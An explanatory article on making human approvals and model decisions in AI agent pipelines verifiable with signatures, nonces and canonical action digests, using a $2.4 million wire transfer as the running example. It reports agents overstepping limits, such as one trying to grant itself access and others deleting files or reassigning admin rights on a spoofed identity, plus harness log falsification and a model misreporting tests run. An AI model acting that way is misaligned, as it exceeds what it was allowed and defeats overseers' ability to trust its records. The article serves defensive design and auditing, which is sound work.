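# Signed Evidence of Human Approvals and Model Decisions in AI Agent Pipelines

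## Records of decisions and how signatures make them checkable

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out using the tools and credentials it has. Agents increasingly hold credentials that let them release payments, delete data or ship code, and some of these actions are irreversible. Other people and systems need to check, before the action or long after it, whether a particular person approved it and which model was involved. Two kinds of statement serve this purpose. An *approval record* is a signed statement that a given approver allowed one specific action. A *model attestation* is a signed or otherwise provable statement that a given model, in a given configuration, produced a given output from a given input. The *evidence producer* is the person or component whose key signs the statement, and the *verifier* is whoever checks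 it.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification for signed approvals, uses the example of a $2.4 million wire transfer. An agent in a company's treasury proposes the transfer, and company policy requires human approval for wires above $100,000. Suppose the company also runs a model that scores transfers for fraud. The pipeline then has four steps: the agent proposes the transfer, the model scores it, a controller (the finance officer who releases large payments) approves it, and a payment system sends the money.

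The records available the next morning usually contain little evidence. The approval tool's database has a row for the transfer with a field set to "approved". The chat channel has the controller's message, "fine, go ahead". The payment system's log has the time, the amount and the account that made the call, often a service account that several programs share. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise assistants, describes an investigator who finds such a service account in the log but no trace of who requested or approved the change. If the fraud score was kept, it is a number beside a model name taken from a configuration file.

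All of this may be accurate, and most of it probably is, but outsiders cannot check it. Schrock notes that human approval is typically a click in a workflow tool, recorded in a database that the tool's operator can alter. When the payment system receives a request with the flag set, it can establish that the request came from the approval tool, but not whether the flag came from the controller's click, an administrator's edit, a faulty default value or a click by the agent itself. An auditor gets an export from the same operator, in which a row written in March looks the same as one rewritten in June. A counterparty, such as the bank that received the money and now faces a dispute, has no access to the database, and the live service may have closed by then. Access controls and backups make tampering harder, but outsiders have to take those on trust too.

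### The tools

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, the function in Schrock's draft, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one digit of the transfer amount gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for the full description of a transfer, as long as every party writes that description as exactly the same bytes, which is the purpose of canonicalization.

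A *key pair* consists of a private key, which its owner keeps, and a public key, which anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a *digital signature* over a message, and anyone with the public key can test it:

- h = SHA-256(message)
- s = Sign(private key, h)
- Verify(public key, h, s) returns true or false

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a value s that passes the test, and a signature that passes for one message fails for any other. Passing the test shows that someone or something with use of the private key signed these bytes, but not who owns the key, when the signing took place, or what the signer's state of mind was. A date inside the message is only the signer's claim, and Schrock points out that a thief with a stolen key could backdate a record without any visible flaw in the signature.

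Many existing logs protect their rows with a secret shared by the writer and reader instead of a key pair. This is faster to compute and detects tampering by anyone who lacks the secret. But any reader who can check a row could also have written it, so people who don't hold the secret have no proof of who did. Schrock's draft therefore forbids shared secrets anywhere on the path that a third party verifies.

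A signature alone does not stop someone from presenting the same approval twice. A *nonce* is a fresh random value that ties a signature to one request. The signer includes it in the signed message, and the verifier accepts only a nonce that it expects and has not seen before. Schrock's draft requires at least 128 random bits, which makes a nonce extremely unlikely to be guessed or repeated by accident.

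A *certificate* is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. To rely on it, a verifier must know who issued it and decide whether to accept that issuer. Another certificate may vouch for the issuer's own key, and this chain must end at a *trust anchor*, a public key that the verifier chose in advance and stores in a safe place.

*Remote attestation* lets a machine prove to a distant party what software it runs. A protected component, such as a trusted execution environment in the processor, measures the software and signs a report of the measurements. The distant party checks the signature and compares the measurements with known-good values.

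With these tools, the controller can approve the transfer using a phone or security key that holds a private key neither the agent nor the approval tool possesses. When the agent proposes the transfer, the approval tool assembles a short statement containing the hash of the transfer, the policy version, the approver's identifier, the payment system's address, a nonce and an expiry time, which in Schrock's example is fifteen minutes after issue. The controller reviews the transfer and consents, and the device signs the statement. The payment system then computes the hash of the transfer it is about to send and compares it with the hash in the statement. It also verifies the signature with a public key it obtained beforehand and checks that the nonce is unused, the statement has not expired and the address in the statement is its own. These checks reject a transfer to a different beneficiary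 account, because the hashes don't match, and a transfer that relies on the previous day's approval, because the nonce has been used or the statement has expired.

The operator of the approval tool can no longer forge the controller's signature, though it can still lose the record or refuse to forward the request. The auditor and the receiving bank can recheck the hash and signature on their own machines with the public key, even if the company's service has shut down. They need other evidence to establish whether the key belongs to the controller and what the phone displayed.

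### Attester, verifier, relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, January 2023), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines terms for exchanges in which one machine must assess another. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards. In one example, close to the wire transfer, a bank's backend might refuse to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state.

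The *attester* is the entity being checked, typically a device. It creates *evidence*, a set of claims about itself such as measurements of its software and configuration. The *verifier* appraises the evidence under a policy, using reference values and endorsements (from the chip's manufacturer, for instance), and issues an *attestation result*. The *relying party* applies its own policy to that result to decide what to do. The two policies can have different owners. A verifier may find that a server meets its policy, while the relying party still refuses a payment above a million because it requires a newer software version for payments that large.

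| Role in RFC 9334 | For the model's score | For the controller's approval, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the scoring model | The phone or security key that signs |
| Verifier | A service that compares the server's report with known-good values | The component that tests hash, signature, nonce and expiry |
| Relying party | The payment system | The payment system |

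The right-hand column is only an analogy. Birkholz and colleagues discuss devices that people use to log in by fingerprint or PIN, but there too the attester is the device. A website needs evidence that the authenticator is sound before it can trust that the authenticator checked a fingerprint. Schrock makes the same distinction, since remote attestation vouches for a platform but doesn't show whether a named human authorized an action. A bank could therefore have flawless evidence about the controller's phone without any evidence that the controller consented.

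Evidence can travel by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server obtains an attestation result from the verifier and presents it wherever it needs to. In the background-check model, the server gives its raw evidence to the payment system, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. In both models, an intermediary carries a message it doesn't need to read. An agent can likewise carry a signed approval to the payment system, because any change on the way breaks the signature, but it can still fail to deliver the approval.

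One entity may hold several roles. For example, the payment system will often both appraise the evidence and act on it, in which case the word "verifier" covers both roles.

### Log entry, authorization, approval record, attestation

People often use the following four terms interchangeably, which causes problems. A *log entry* is a note that a component wrote about an event. An *authorization* is permission to act from a system or person with the power to grant it. An *approval record* is evidence that someone said yes. An *attestation*, in the sense of RFC 9334, is evidence about a machine or the software on it, including a model.

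In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) constructs a case in which two log entries look almost the same. A firm's document agent emails attachments, and firm policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment beforehand through an authorization server, which records the permission as a grant. The agent's entry for the first email names such a grant. The server's records show that the user approved it at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the mail gateway delivered a matching file four seconds later. The entry for the second email, to a press address, contains no grant, only a confirmation in the agent's chat window under the same user's name. If the server's log is complete, no grant exists for that email, and sending it broke the policy.

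The chat confirmation may have been sincere, but it was still the agent's own interface recording a click. Zhao quotes an IETF working-group draft under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Signing the agent's log would not have helped, because signatures protect existing entries but cannot reveal entries that were never written. In a later variation, Zhao gives the agent a signed log that passes every test and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account.

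Actions that are permitted but never approved are just as common. An agent with a valid access token may have authority to make a certain kind of payment, even if no human has looked at the particular payment it is making. Schrock calls this the action gap, and gives the example of a fraudster who takes over a business email account and has a supplier's bank details changed. Every step happens inside a valid session and through approved channels.

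An agent can also have a user's approval but lack permission for what it tries to do. Vuppala's account in Biometric Update describes a test agent that was supposed to file an access request for a user. After being told that the resource's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself. In the design Vuppala recommends, the application refuses to let it. The user's sign-in and confirmation are genuine, but she confirmed only the filing of a request, and neither gives the agent administrator rights.

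Schrock therefore writes of the draft's signed record, "A receipt is evidence, not authorization." The controller's signature is only one input to the decision to move the money. The authorization server or the payment system must first check whether the controller has authority over this account today and whether the policy has changed since the signature. Schrock's procedure for checking an approval before execution can end in "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate", which applies when, for example, the current policy is unavailable. Even "satisfied" means only that the evidence is in order. The evidence at that stage also contains no claim that the transfer took place.

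If a payment system executes every transfer that arrives with a valid approval record, the record works as permission only because of that rule. The system's owner can tighten the rule overnight without changing any signatures. An approval from last week would still be good evidence that the controller said yes then, but it may no longer be enough for the system to execute the transfer.

### How much weight a draft carries

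Much of the technical writing on this subject is in Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them. The IETF says that these drafts "have no formal status", that anyone can write one and that the opinions in them are the authors' alone. RFC 9334 has a higher status because it went through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community, but it is informational and not a standard.

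Schrock's draft is an individual one and a work in progress. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., the company behind the scheme, and the draft's IETF page lists no working group or responsible area director. The "Standards Track" label on the front page gives only the draft's intended status. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) also began as an individual draft, but an IETF working group adopted it, and its successor is the draft that Zhao quotes on confirmations. Adoption means that a group has agreed to work on a text, not that it agrees with the content.

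Individual drafts also change fast. Schrock's went through thirteen versions between June and August 2026, and its central claim narrowed. In the first version, Schrock promised to bind "a named, accountable human approver" to one exact action. The August version binds "an enrolled approver key" to the action and leaves whoever keeps the list of approvers to link that key to a person. The later wording is more accurate because a signature shows only which key was used. The draft is most useful as a careful inventory of what an approval record must contain and the limits of its guarantees. It is weak evidence of settled practice because, by Schrock's own account, the reference software does not yet exercise three of the mandatory mechanisms.

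Whichever format prevails, a verifier checking a signed record must establish who or what made the decision and exactly what was decided. The decision may have come from the controller, someone else using the controller's phone, the agent, the named model, or a cheaper model under the same name. For a payment, what was decided includes the amount, the beneficiary and the number of times the payment may be sent.

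## What makes evidence spoofable

The payment system never sees the controller press a button. It receives a statement and a signature, looks up a public key, and has to base every conclusion about the approval on those bytes. The central argument about spoofing starts from that fact:

1. A verifier sees only bytes: a statement, a signature and a public key.
2. If the signature is valid, the matching private key signed the statement.
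3. Anyone who can cause that key to sign the statement can produce the record.
4. So a valid record shows that some member of this group caused the signature, without showing which one.

For the record to establish that the controller approved the transfer, the group in the third premise (K) must contain only the controller, and it must be true that the controller would sign only to approve.

The second premise depends on the verifier having the right public key. Anyone can generate a key pair and attach the public half to a forged record, so if the verifier takes the key from the record itself, K includes everyone. *CATP* (2026), a protocol for signed audit evidence about agents' tool calls, therefore requires the verifier to obtain the trusted key independently.

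Getting a system to sign something, as in the third premise, is easier than stealing its key. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a vendor's audit ledger whose signing keys never leave a key-management service. An operator with access to both the database and the signing function could still rewrite the ledger's history and sign it again. A customer who had kept an earlier export could detect the rewrite but not prevent it.

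An agent with access to a signer may still be unable to get arbitrary statements signed, because the signer can write part of the statement itself. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, "approved by person p" counts as proven only if the signer created the approval request and the person configured as p answered it. The signer also records whether the approver was a software agent and whether the requester approved its own request. An agent can ask such a signer for an approval but can't choose the answer. K therefore depends on both the key and the statement.

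The same argument works in terms of probability:

- odds of approval given the record = prior odds × P(record if approved) / P(record if not approved)

If a compromised agent can produce the record, it may do so in either case. The fraction is then 1, and the record doesn't change the odds. If only the controller's phone can produce the record, the denominator falls to the chance of theft, deception or a careless tap, and the record changes the odds a lot.

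Zhao proves a strict version for audits. If two possible histories of the same month leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable" in both. This situation arises when policy requires a person's approval for each action, but only the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) records approvals. For every history in which all the approvals are genuine, there is another with the same records in which one of them never happened. A rule that never errs therefore cannot confirm that every action was approved, however many signatures the audited party adds. Working auditors accept some risk of error, so they may still believe the claim, but their confidence then comes from trusting the audited party.

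### The agent's reach

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, treat the agent as fully adversarial and define its *reach* as every position it controls: its memory and the text it is working from, the tools it can call and the outputs it reads, every channel it reads or writes (including the chat with its user), its host, and any credential stored there. The adversary is anything that can act from those positions, whether a malfunctioning agent or a stranger whose instructions the agent picked up from a web page.

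A verifier can't tell whether something the agent read earlier is now steering it, even if the model usually behaves well. In *aiAuthZ*, a design for an authorization gateway, Kodathala (2026) gave 15 language models eight scenarios in which someone without authority tried to obtain a dangerous tool call. Among the models that completed all eight, the best refused in every scenario and the worst in only three. Each scenario ran five times, and a single dangerous call counted as a failure, so these figures show worst-case behavior, not how often the models fail. They are still enough to rule out relying on the model's own refusal as the safeguard.

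In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose identity checks and approvals were both open to attack. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines and had email, chat accounts, file storage and command-line access. In one case, an agent accepted a chat display name as proof of ownership, deleted its own files and reassigned administrative access. It had rejected the same name in a different channel, where it checked the account's fixed identifier.

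Kodathala and colleagues point to two more cases in the same study in which the confirmation was circular. One agent took its confirmations from the person who had made the request. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted a message, but then asked the possibly compromised account to vouch for itself. None of these confirmations was independent of the request. Shapira and colleagues suggest fixed account identifiers as a partial remedy within one chat platform, and conclude that agents remain vulnerable as long as they rely on presented identity instead of cryptographic or multi-factor authentication. Their study is exploratory and its agents had unusually few restrictions, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

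### One statement, four signers

Suppose the record always reads "approved by the controller" and only the signer changes.

If the agent's own process holds the key, K includes everything the agent can reach. The signature proves that this process, or whatever controlled it, issued the statement. *PCM* prohibits self-attestation because an agent that signs its own results can give them any label. The record still has some value as evidence against the agent's operator, who will find it hard to claim that an outsider wrote it.

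The *runtime*, or harness, is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, carries out the tool calls and writes the log. If the runtime holds the key where no tool can reach it, the model can't produce a record by writing "approved" in a reply. K then consists of the runtime's code and anyone who can change that code or control the host. The signature proves only that the runtime entered an approval in its log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of protection in *Hearsay*. They gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own log, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, and then made the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it protects entries only after the harness has written them.

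A *gateway* is a service outside the agent's reach that holds a proposed action, requests approval and then executes or releases the action. Its signature proves that it registered an approval under the controller's account. A payment system in the same company can reasonably rely on this signature, but the receiving bank has more reason to hesitate because the company runs the gateway and company administrators can make it sign. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) excludes gateways in the operator's own infrastructure from the acceptable signers for this reason.

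An *authenticator* on the controller's phone holds the key and signs after a user gesture such as a fingerprint. K then includes only those who can unlock the phone and make the gesture, provided that enrolment correctly tied the key to the controller. Neither the agent nor the company's administrators can produce the record. The signature proves that the controller's authenticator signed the hash of this transfer for this request. Kodathala and colleagues verified that claim in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, assuming only that nobody else could enrol the first key. To verify the stronger claim that the controller approved this transfer, they also had to assume that the approval page is honest and that the controller decides from the trusted text on it.

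Keeping the key out of the agent's reach achieves little if the signer only repeats what the agent reports. A gateway that signs "approved by the controller" because the agent's request contained those words is only signing the agent's claim. The signer needs to have observed the event. Figuera therefore proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt for what it received. In the wire example, the payment system could prove that the instruction arrived, but not that the controller approved it, because it did not observe the approval. Figuera concedes that a service may collude with the operator and that services have little incentive to issue receipts today.

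*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) has a separate party check each precondition of an action and sign the result with its own key, so not even the central hub can forge another party's statement. The fraud check and the controller's approval would then carry different signatures, and a compromised fraud model could not forge the approval.

### Six capabilities the agent must lack

An agent that can't make the key sign may still misuse a genuine answer. Kodathala and colleagues define six weaknesses of an *approval factor*, which is whatever the approver supplies to say yes, such as a code, a click or a signature. Given an adversary that controls exactly the agent's reach, the factor is:

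- *readable* if the adversary can observe or reconstruct an accepted response, for example a one-time code typed into the agent's chat;
- *forgeable* if it can compute an accepted response without the approver, for example because the secret is on its host;
- *answerable* if the response travels through a channel within reach;
- *overlayable* if it can influence what the approver sees other than through the action itself or a region marked as untrusted;
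- *substitutable* if a response to one action lets a different action execute;
- *replayable* if one response causes two executions, or an execution in another session.

Any one of these six weaknesses makes the approval "single-factor with respect to the agent". A factor's location matters more than its type. A passkey (a key pair for logging in without a password) normally counts as something the user has, but a passkey on the agent's host isn't independent of the agent. Even a factor with none of these weaknesses doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a controller can approve a harmful transfer that the phone displays accurately.

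### Why shared-key codes fail as third-party evidence

Records protected by a shared secret usually contain a *message authentication code* (MAC), computed with a secret key s:

- tag = MAC(s, message)
- Check(s, message, tag) returns true if MAC(s, message) equals the tag

Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so K includes every party able to check the record. Suppose the company shows the bank an approval tagged with a key s that the controller's device shares with the gateway. The bank needs s to check the tag, but even with s it can't tell whether the device or the gateway made it.

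Kodathala's gateway could forge its own receipts because it has every user's secret key. It issues these keys and requires a tag on every message, computed over the user, the session, a hash of the content, a nonce and the time. For each accepted message it also issues a receipt, a QR code containing another tag. Across eight conditions, including screenshots and repeated image compression, an average of 94% of the receipts verified. None of 25 attempts with a wrong key succeeded, but those attempts simulate strangers, who have no key, rather than the gateway itself. Kodathala acknowledges that the design does not provide third-party non-repudiation. The receipts survive image damage because of the QR format's error correction, so a public-key signature in the same format should survive about as well.

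In a later Tamarin analysis, Kodathala and colleagues replaced the phone's signature with a message authentication code (MAC), which relies on a shared key, and changed nothing else in the protocol. The approval still applied to one action, could be used only once and stayed independent of the agent. Only non-repudiation failed. A MAC is therefore adequate between a gateway and a payment system that trust each other, but it can't settle a dispute between them or prove the approval to the bank.

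### Forms of spoofing and the checks that stop them

Each form of spoofing below can occur even when every signature involved is valid.

| Form | Property it breaks | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented approval | Independence from the agent | Accept only keys that sign outside the agent's reach |
| Impersonated approver | Human identity | Match the signature to the key enrolled for that approver, and ignore display names and chat text |
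| Reused approval | Freshness and single use | Check nonce and expiry, and mark the approval as used in one indivisible step |
| Swapped action | Binding | Recompute the action's hash before execution and compare it with the signed one |
| Misleading display | Trusted rendering | Show text that code outside the agent's reach computes from the action |
| Self-enrolled key | Link between key and person | Confirm identity at enrolment, and take public keys from an independent list |
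| Machine posing as human | Human presence | Require proof of a user gesture on an approved type of device |
| Substituted model | Model identity | Check a model attestation from a signer that observed the model run |
| Missing record | Completeness | Compare the log with one that another party writes |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, lists model substitution as a threat, which it calls "model swapping". It also lists repudiation, where a human owner denies responsibility for an agent's actions. Spoofable records make repudiation easier. If the agent could have produced the approval, a controller who approved a bad transfer can blame the agent, and the company has no evidence to the contrary.

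Unlike the other rows, a missing record leaves the verifier with nothing to test. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, warns that a missing receipt does not prove that nothing happened. The payment system can protect against a missing approval by refusing to act without an approval record. A later auditor needs a second source to detect a missing record, such as the mail gateway in Zhao's example of the unlogged email.

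### What current runtimes provide

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds approval prompts in 15 of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Kodathala and colleagues examined what such a prompt provides in ten runtimes that developers use to build agents. They tested nine by running a separate test program for each in an isolated environment, with a stub in place of the language model so that the results would depend only on the runtime's code. For the tenth, OpenClaw 2026.10.3, they read the released code because its approval loop needs a live model. One of the nine, smolagents 1.26.0, has no approval mechanism, while CrewAI and AutoGen each have two, so the results have twelve rows.

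The binding test asks whether anyone can change an action after the approver has said yes. A runtime passes if it resists both a party that can call its function for resuming a paused run and a party that can write to its stored state. It gets a partial result if it resists only the first of these, and it fails if the first can change what executes. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight rows:

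| Runtime | Version | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Pass |
| AutoGen (approval function) | 0.7.5 | Pass |
| Model Context Protocol Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Pass |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partial |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | Fail |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | Fail |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Fail |
| CrewAI (hook before each tool call) | 1.15.27 | Fail, low severity |

The executed tests produced three passes, one partial result and four failures. They cover each runtime's documented mechanism. A careful developer can close several of the gaps, for example by resuming runs only from a trusted service. Kodathala and colleagues did not test three widely used proprietary tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. They also present their own gateway as a reference defence, though they have published the test programs so that others can repeat the audit.

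The researchers concluded from reading the programming interfaces that no runtime produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags. This finding matters most for evidence, but it has weaker support. These verdicts are among 32 that the researchers label as judgments and exclude from their counts. They also exclude their verdict that the agent can reach the approvals, because their definitions make any approval function that runs in the agent's own process reachable, regardless of the test result.

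Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about run records in general. They found that none of sixteen agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. Three keep a log that the runtime itself writes, and the other thirteen keep nothing of the kind. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, citing file and line, and a model from another vendor gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen. Either audit could have missed a feature, but the two checked for different things and found the same gap, and an unsigned flag is easy to recognize in code.

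A system can also bind an approval to specific arguments without leaving reliable evidence of that approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a resumed run whose arguments have changed. This protects the company while the agent is working, but an auditor a month later would find only a flag.

### When a signer inside the runtime is good enough

*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) argues for keeping the signer close to the agent. A wrapper between the model's reasoning loop and the tools signs a receipt for every call. The paper claims that this provides authenticity, because nobody can add a fake receipt without the signing key, and non-repudiation, because the agent cannot deny the action. Both claims assume that the agent cannot reach the key and that the wrapper is honest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a similar design more explicitly. The key and the log sit outside the tools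 that the agent can call, but the component that collects the log must be trusted, and it records only the calls that reach it.

This is enough for much everyday work. If a model reports running a test that it never ran, the runtime's log will show that it didn't. Developers who debug failed runs and teams that review incidents on their own machines already trust the runtime, and a signature protects them against later edits by anyone without the key. Even unsigned records are useful for diagnosis. When Dai and colleagues gave three language models the runtime's record of a coding task, the models correctly named the fault in 74 to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code.

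One result from Kodathala and colleagues supports a local design more strongly. A confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own host matched the phone in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed only because the phone version offered standing approvals and the local version did not. However, the experiments compromised the agent and never the host's display, so they could not have shown an advantage for the phone. Kodathala and colleagues consider the second device worthwhile when the host may be compromised, or when someone else must be able to check the approval later.

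A signer inside the runtime is not enough to settle a dispute about the runtime or its operator. Runtimes can also lose information without an attack. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, 28 times, and its record omitted tool calls in 19 of those runs. Reading the records carefully doesn't reliably reveal tampering either. When the researchers changed one entry in each of 115 records, one model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones. A human panel, deciding by majority, caught 37%.

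Dai and colleagues got much better results by adding a second log, stored where the runtime could not write. It recorded the traffic between the runtime and the model, and the processes that the runtime started. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The method assumes an honest operator unless someone else, such as the model provider, keeps a copy. Evidence of an approval also needs a signer that observed the approver's answer, and the test did not cover approvals because the researchers answered every confirmation prompt in advance.

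A team could reasonably let its runtime sign the record of a reversible change to a test database. But for the $2.4 million transfer, the receiving bank needs a signature from a key that neither the agent nor the company's administrators can use.

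## Binding an approval to one exact action

The receiving bank can rely on a signature from the controller's phone only if the signature covers this transfer and no other. This property, called *binding*, means that if an action executes under an approval, the approver's signature covers the digest of that action and no other. Kodathala and colleagues compare it to European payment rules from 2018, which tie the code for a remote payment to the amount and the payee, so changing either one invalidates the code. Agents need a wider version of this rule, in which the digest covers the complete action, because the harm may lie in an email's blind-copied recipient or a command's last argument.

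### The wire transfer, field by field

Schrock's draft first represents the $2.4 million transfer as an *action object* written in JSON, a common text format made of named fields. The object lists the type of action, the transfer's number in the treasury system, the amount and currency, the beneficiary, the agent that proposed the transfer, the policy that applies, and the time of the request. It contains a hash of the beneficiary's account number, not the number itself, because many people may later read the record. Anyone could discover the number by hashing every plausible account number and looking for a match, so the draft allows a random value, called a salt, to be included in the hash. The payment system must know the salt to recompute the hash.

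JSON lets software put the fields in any order and add spaces anywhere, and each variant has a different hash. Canonicalization removes these differences. The draft uses RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and allows only one spelling for each number and string. The transfer then reads as follows, except that the real text has no line breaks and includes the full account hash:

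```
{"action_type":"wire.release","ep_version":"1.0",
"initiator":"ep:entity:agent-recon-7",
"parameters":{"amount":"2400000.00",
"beneficiary_account_hash":"sha256:...","currency":"USD"},
"policy_id":"ep:policy:wires-over-100k@v12",
"requested_at":"2026-06-09T17:21:04Z",
"target":{"resource":"wire/8841","system":"treasury.example"}}
```

The SHA-256 hash of these bytes is the *action digest*. Because the object includes the transfer number, two payments of the same amount to the same supplier have different digests.

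The statement that the controller's phone signs is a second JSON object, the *authorization context*, which includes this digest:

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Action digest | Begins with 9f2c |
| Policy digest | Begins with 77ab |
| Audience | The payment system's address |
| Approver | The controller, as the first of two approvers |
| Authorization instance | A random value for this request |
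| Nonce | A random value for this approver |
| Issued | 17:21:05 |
| Expires | 17:36:05 |

The signature then depends on everything above it:

- d = SHA-256(JCS(action object))
- c = SHA-256(JCS(authorization context)), where the context contains d
- s = Sign(controller's private key, c)

The example policy requires two approvers. The second approver signs a context with the same action digest and authorization instance as the first, but a different nonce. The shared instance prevents anyone from combining one person's signature on this request with another person's signature on an earlier, abandoned request for the same transfer. The payment system, or a component it trusts, must issue the authorization instance, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two requests match.

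Suppose someone changes the amount to $2,410,000 after the controller has signed. The d that the payment system recomputes then no longer matches the one in the signed context. If the attacker also writes the new digest into the context, c changes and the old signature fails. Other changes fail at other checks:

| What changes | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Amount or payee | The recomputed action digest must equal the signed one |
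| Policy version | The digest of the current policy must equal the signed one |
| System that receives the approval | The signed audience must equal that system's own configured address |
| Time of use, for example 17:40 | The clock must be within the signed period |
| One signature comes from another request | The authorization instance must equal the one registered for this request |

The policy digest covers the policy's content, so the approval also fails if someone edits the rules but keeps the label "v12". The audience matters when a company has several payment systems, since an approval meant for a test system would otherwise also work in production. The audience is easy to forget, and an earlier revision of the draft mentioned one in its abstract but left it out of the example. Schrock has published 27 test cases for this procedure, including a changed action and a wrong audience,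 but they come from the same code repository as the only verifier that runs them. They show that the rules are precise enough to program, but nobody has yet shown that two independent programs produce the same results.

### Making two programs write the same bytes

The phone, the approval tool and the payment system may come from different companies, and all of them must compute the same digest. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong, even with a perfect hash function. If a harmless action and a harmful one produce the same bytes, an approval for the first is also valid for the second. If the same action produces different bytes in two places, the approver may review one version while the executing system checks another.

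Two different actions can produce the same signed text if their fields are simply joined end to end. Request 12 with nonce 345 and request 123 with nonce 45 both become 12345, so a signature for one is also valid for the other. A JSON object avoids this problem because each value has a name and a clear end. Joining is also safe when the text can be split back into fields in only one way, for example when all fields but one have a fixed length.

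Numbers can cause hash mismatches because programming languages write them differently. Python writes one hundred as 100.0 if it is stored as a floating-point number, whereas RFC 8785 requires 100. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in the code for Microsoft's approval protocol, which hashes such numbers the way Python writes them. A verifier in another language would compute a different hash for three of their five sample values. It would then reject a genuine approval, but the mismatch doesn't let a false one through.

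Very large integers are more dangerous, because many programs round integers above 2^53 − 1 (about nine quadrillion), which can turn two different transaction numbers into the same number. Schrock's draft rejects such integers and all fractions, so the transfer's amount is written as text. The draft also rejects objects in which a field name occurs twice. If an object has two fields named "amount", one program may read the first and another the second, even though both programs received identical bytes. Schrock notes that the project's test programs perform this check, but the verifier packages, which receive data that other software has already parsed, do not. Developers who install only a verifier package must add the check themselves.

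The digest would cover an argument that the approval tool doesn't recognize, but neither the policy nor the text on the phone would account for the argument's effect. ASU (Agent Step-Up), the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, therefore uses closed lists of typed arguments for tools and denies any call with an argument outside its tool's list. A call may contain at most one amount and one currency, and the gateway never adds amounts together, so a negative second amount can't make a large payment look small. Calls to tools without a list of typed arguments always need approval, and the phone shows a warning.

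Even byte-identical calls can have different effects at different times. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses "stale consent" for cases where the approved call stays the same but an alias, a default value or the state of a database changes. "Pay the supplier's account on file" and "Delete all inactive customers" are examples, because the records they depend on can change after the approval. The paper proposes dry-running risky actions and asking the user to approve the resulting effect.

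The digest should therefore contain the account number, not the phrase "on file". Before computing the digest, ASU converts file paths to absolute form. It also follows symbolic links (file names that point to other files) if the gateway's own machine will execute the action. The digest can include a hash of the content of any script or attachment the action uses. Yu and colleagues state the general rule that no input affecting what the action is allowed to do may enter after the approval. Some names can't be resolved that early because their meaning is defined only in the receiving system. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that, just before execution, checks the meaning of such names against a trusted snapshot of the receiving system.

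### Using an approval once

The payment system could execute the approved transfer twice without changing a byte of it. To prevent this, it must check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step, called *consumption*. If it checks first and marks the approval a moment later, two copies of the request can both pass the check before the approval is marked. In the example, the controller signs at 17:24:40 and the payment system consumes the approval at 17:25:02. A second request at 17:26 fails, even though the approval does not expire until 17:36.

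Consuming an approval prevents its reuse only within one shared store. If a payment system has two data centers with separate databases, each can accept the same approval once, because both use the same audience address. Schrock therefore limits the single-use promise to systems that share one store, and notes that nobody can tell from a receipt alone whether an independent system has also acted on it.

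The mark showing that an approval has been used must also survive a restart. Kodathala and colleagues tested this in their audit of agent runtimes. In five of them (the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI), an approved action executed a second time after the researchers restored an earlier state of the run. The approvals had no nonce or expiry time of their own, and restoring the run also removed the record of their use. Keeping that record in a store outside the run's state solves this.

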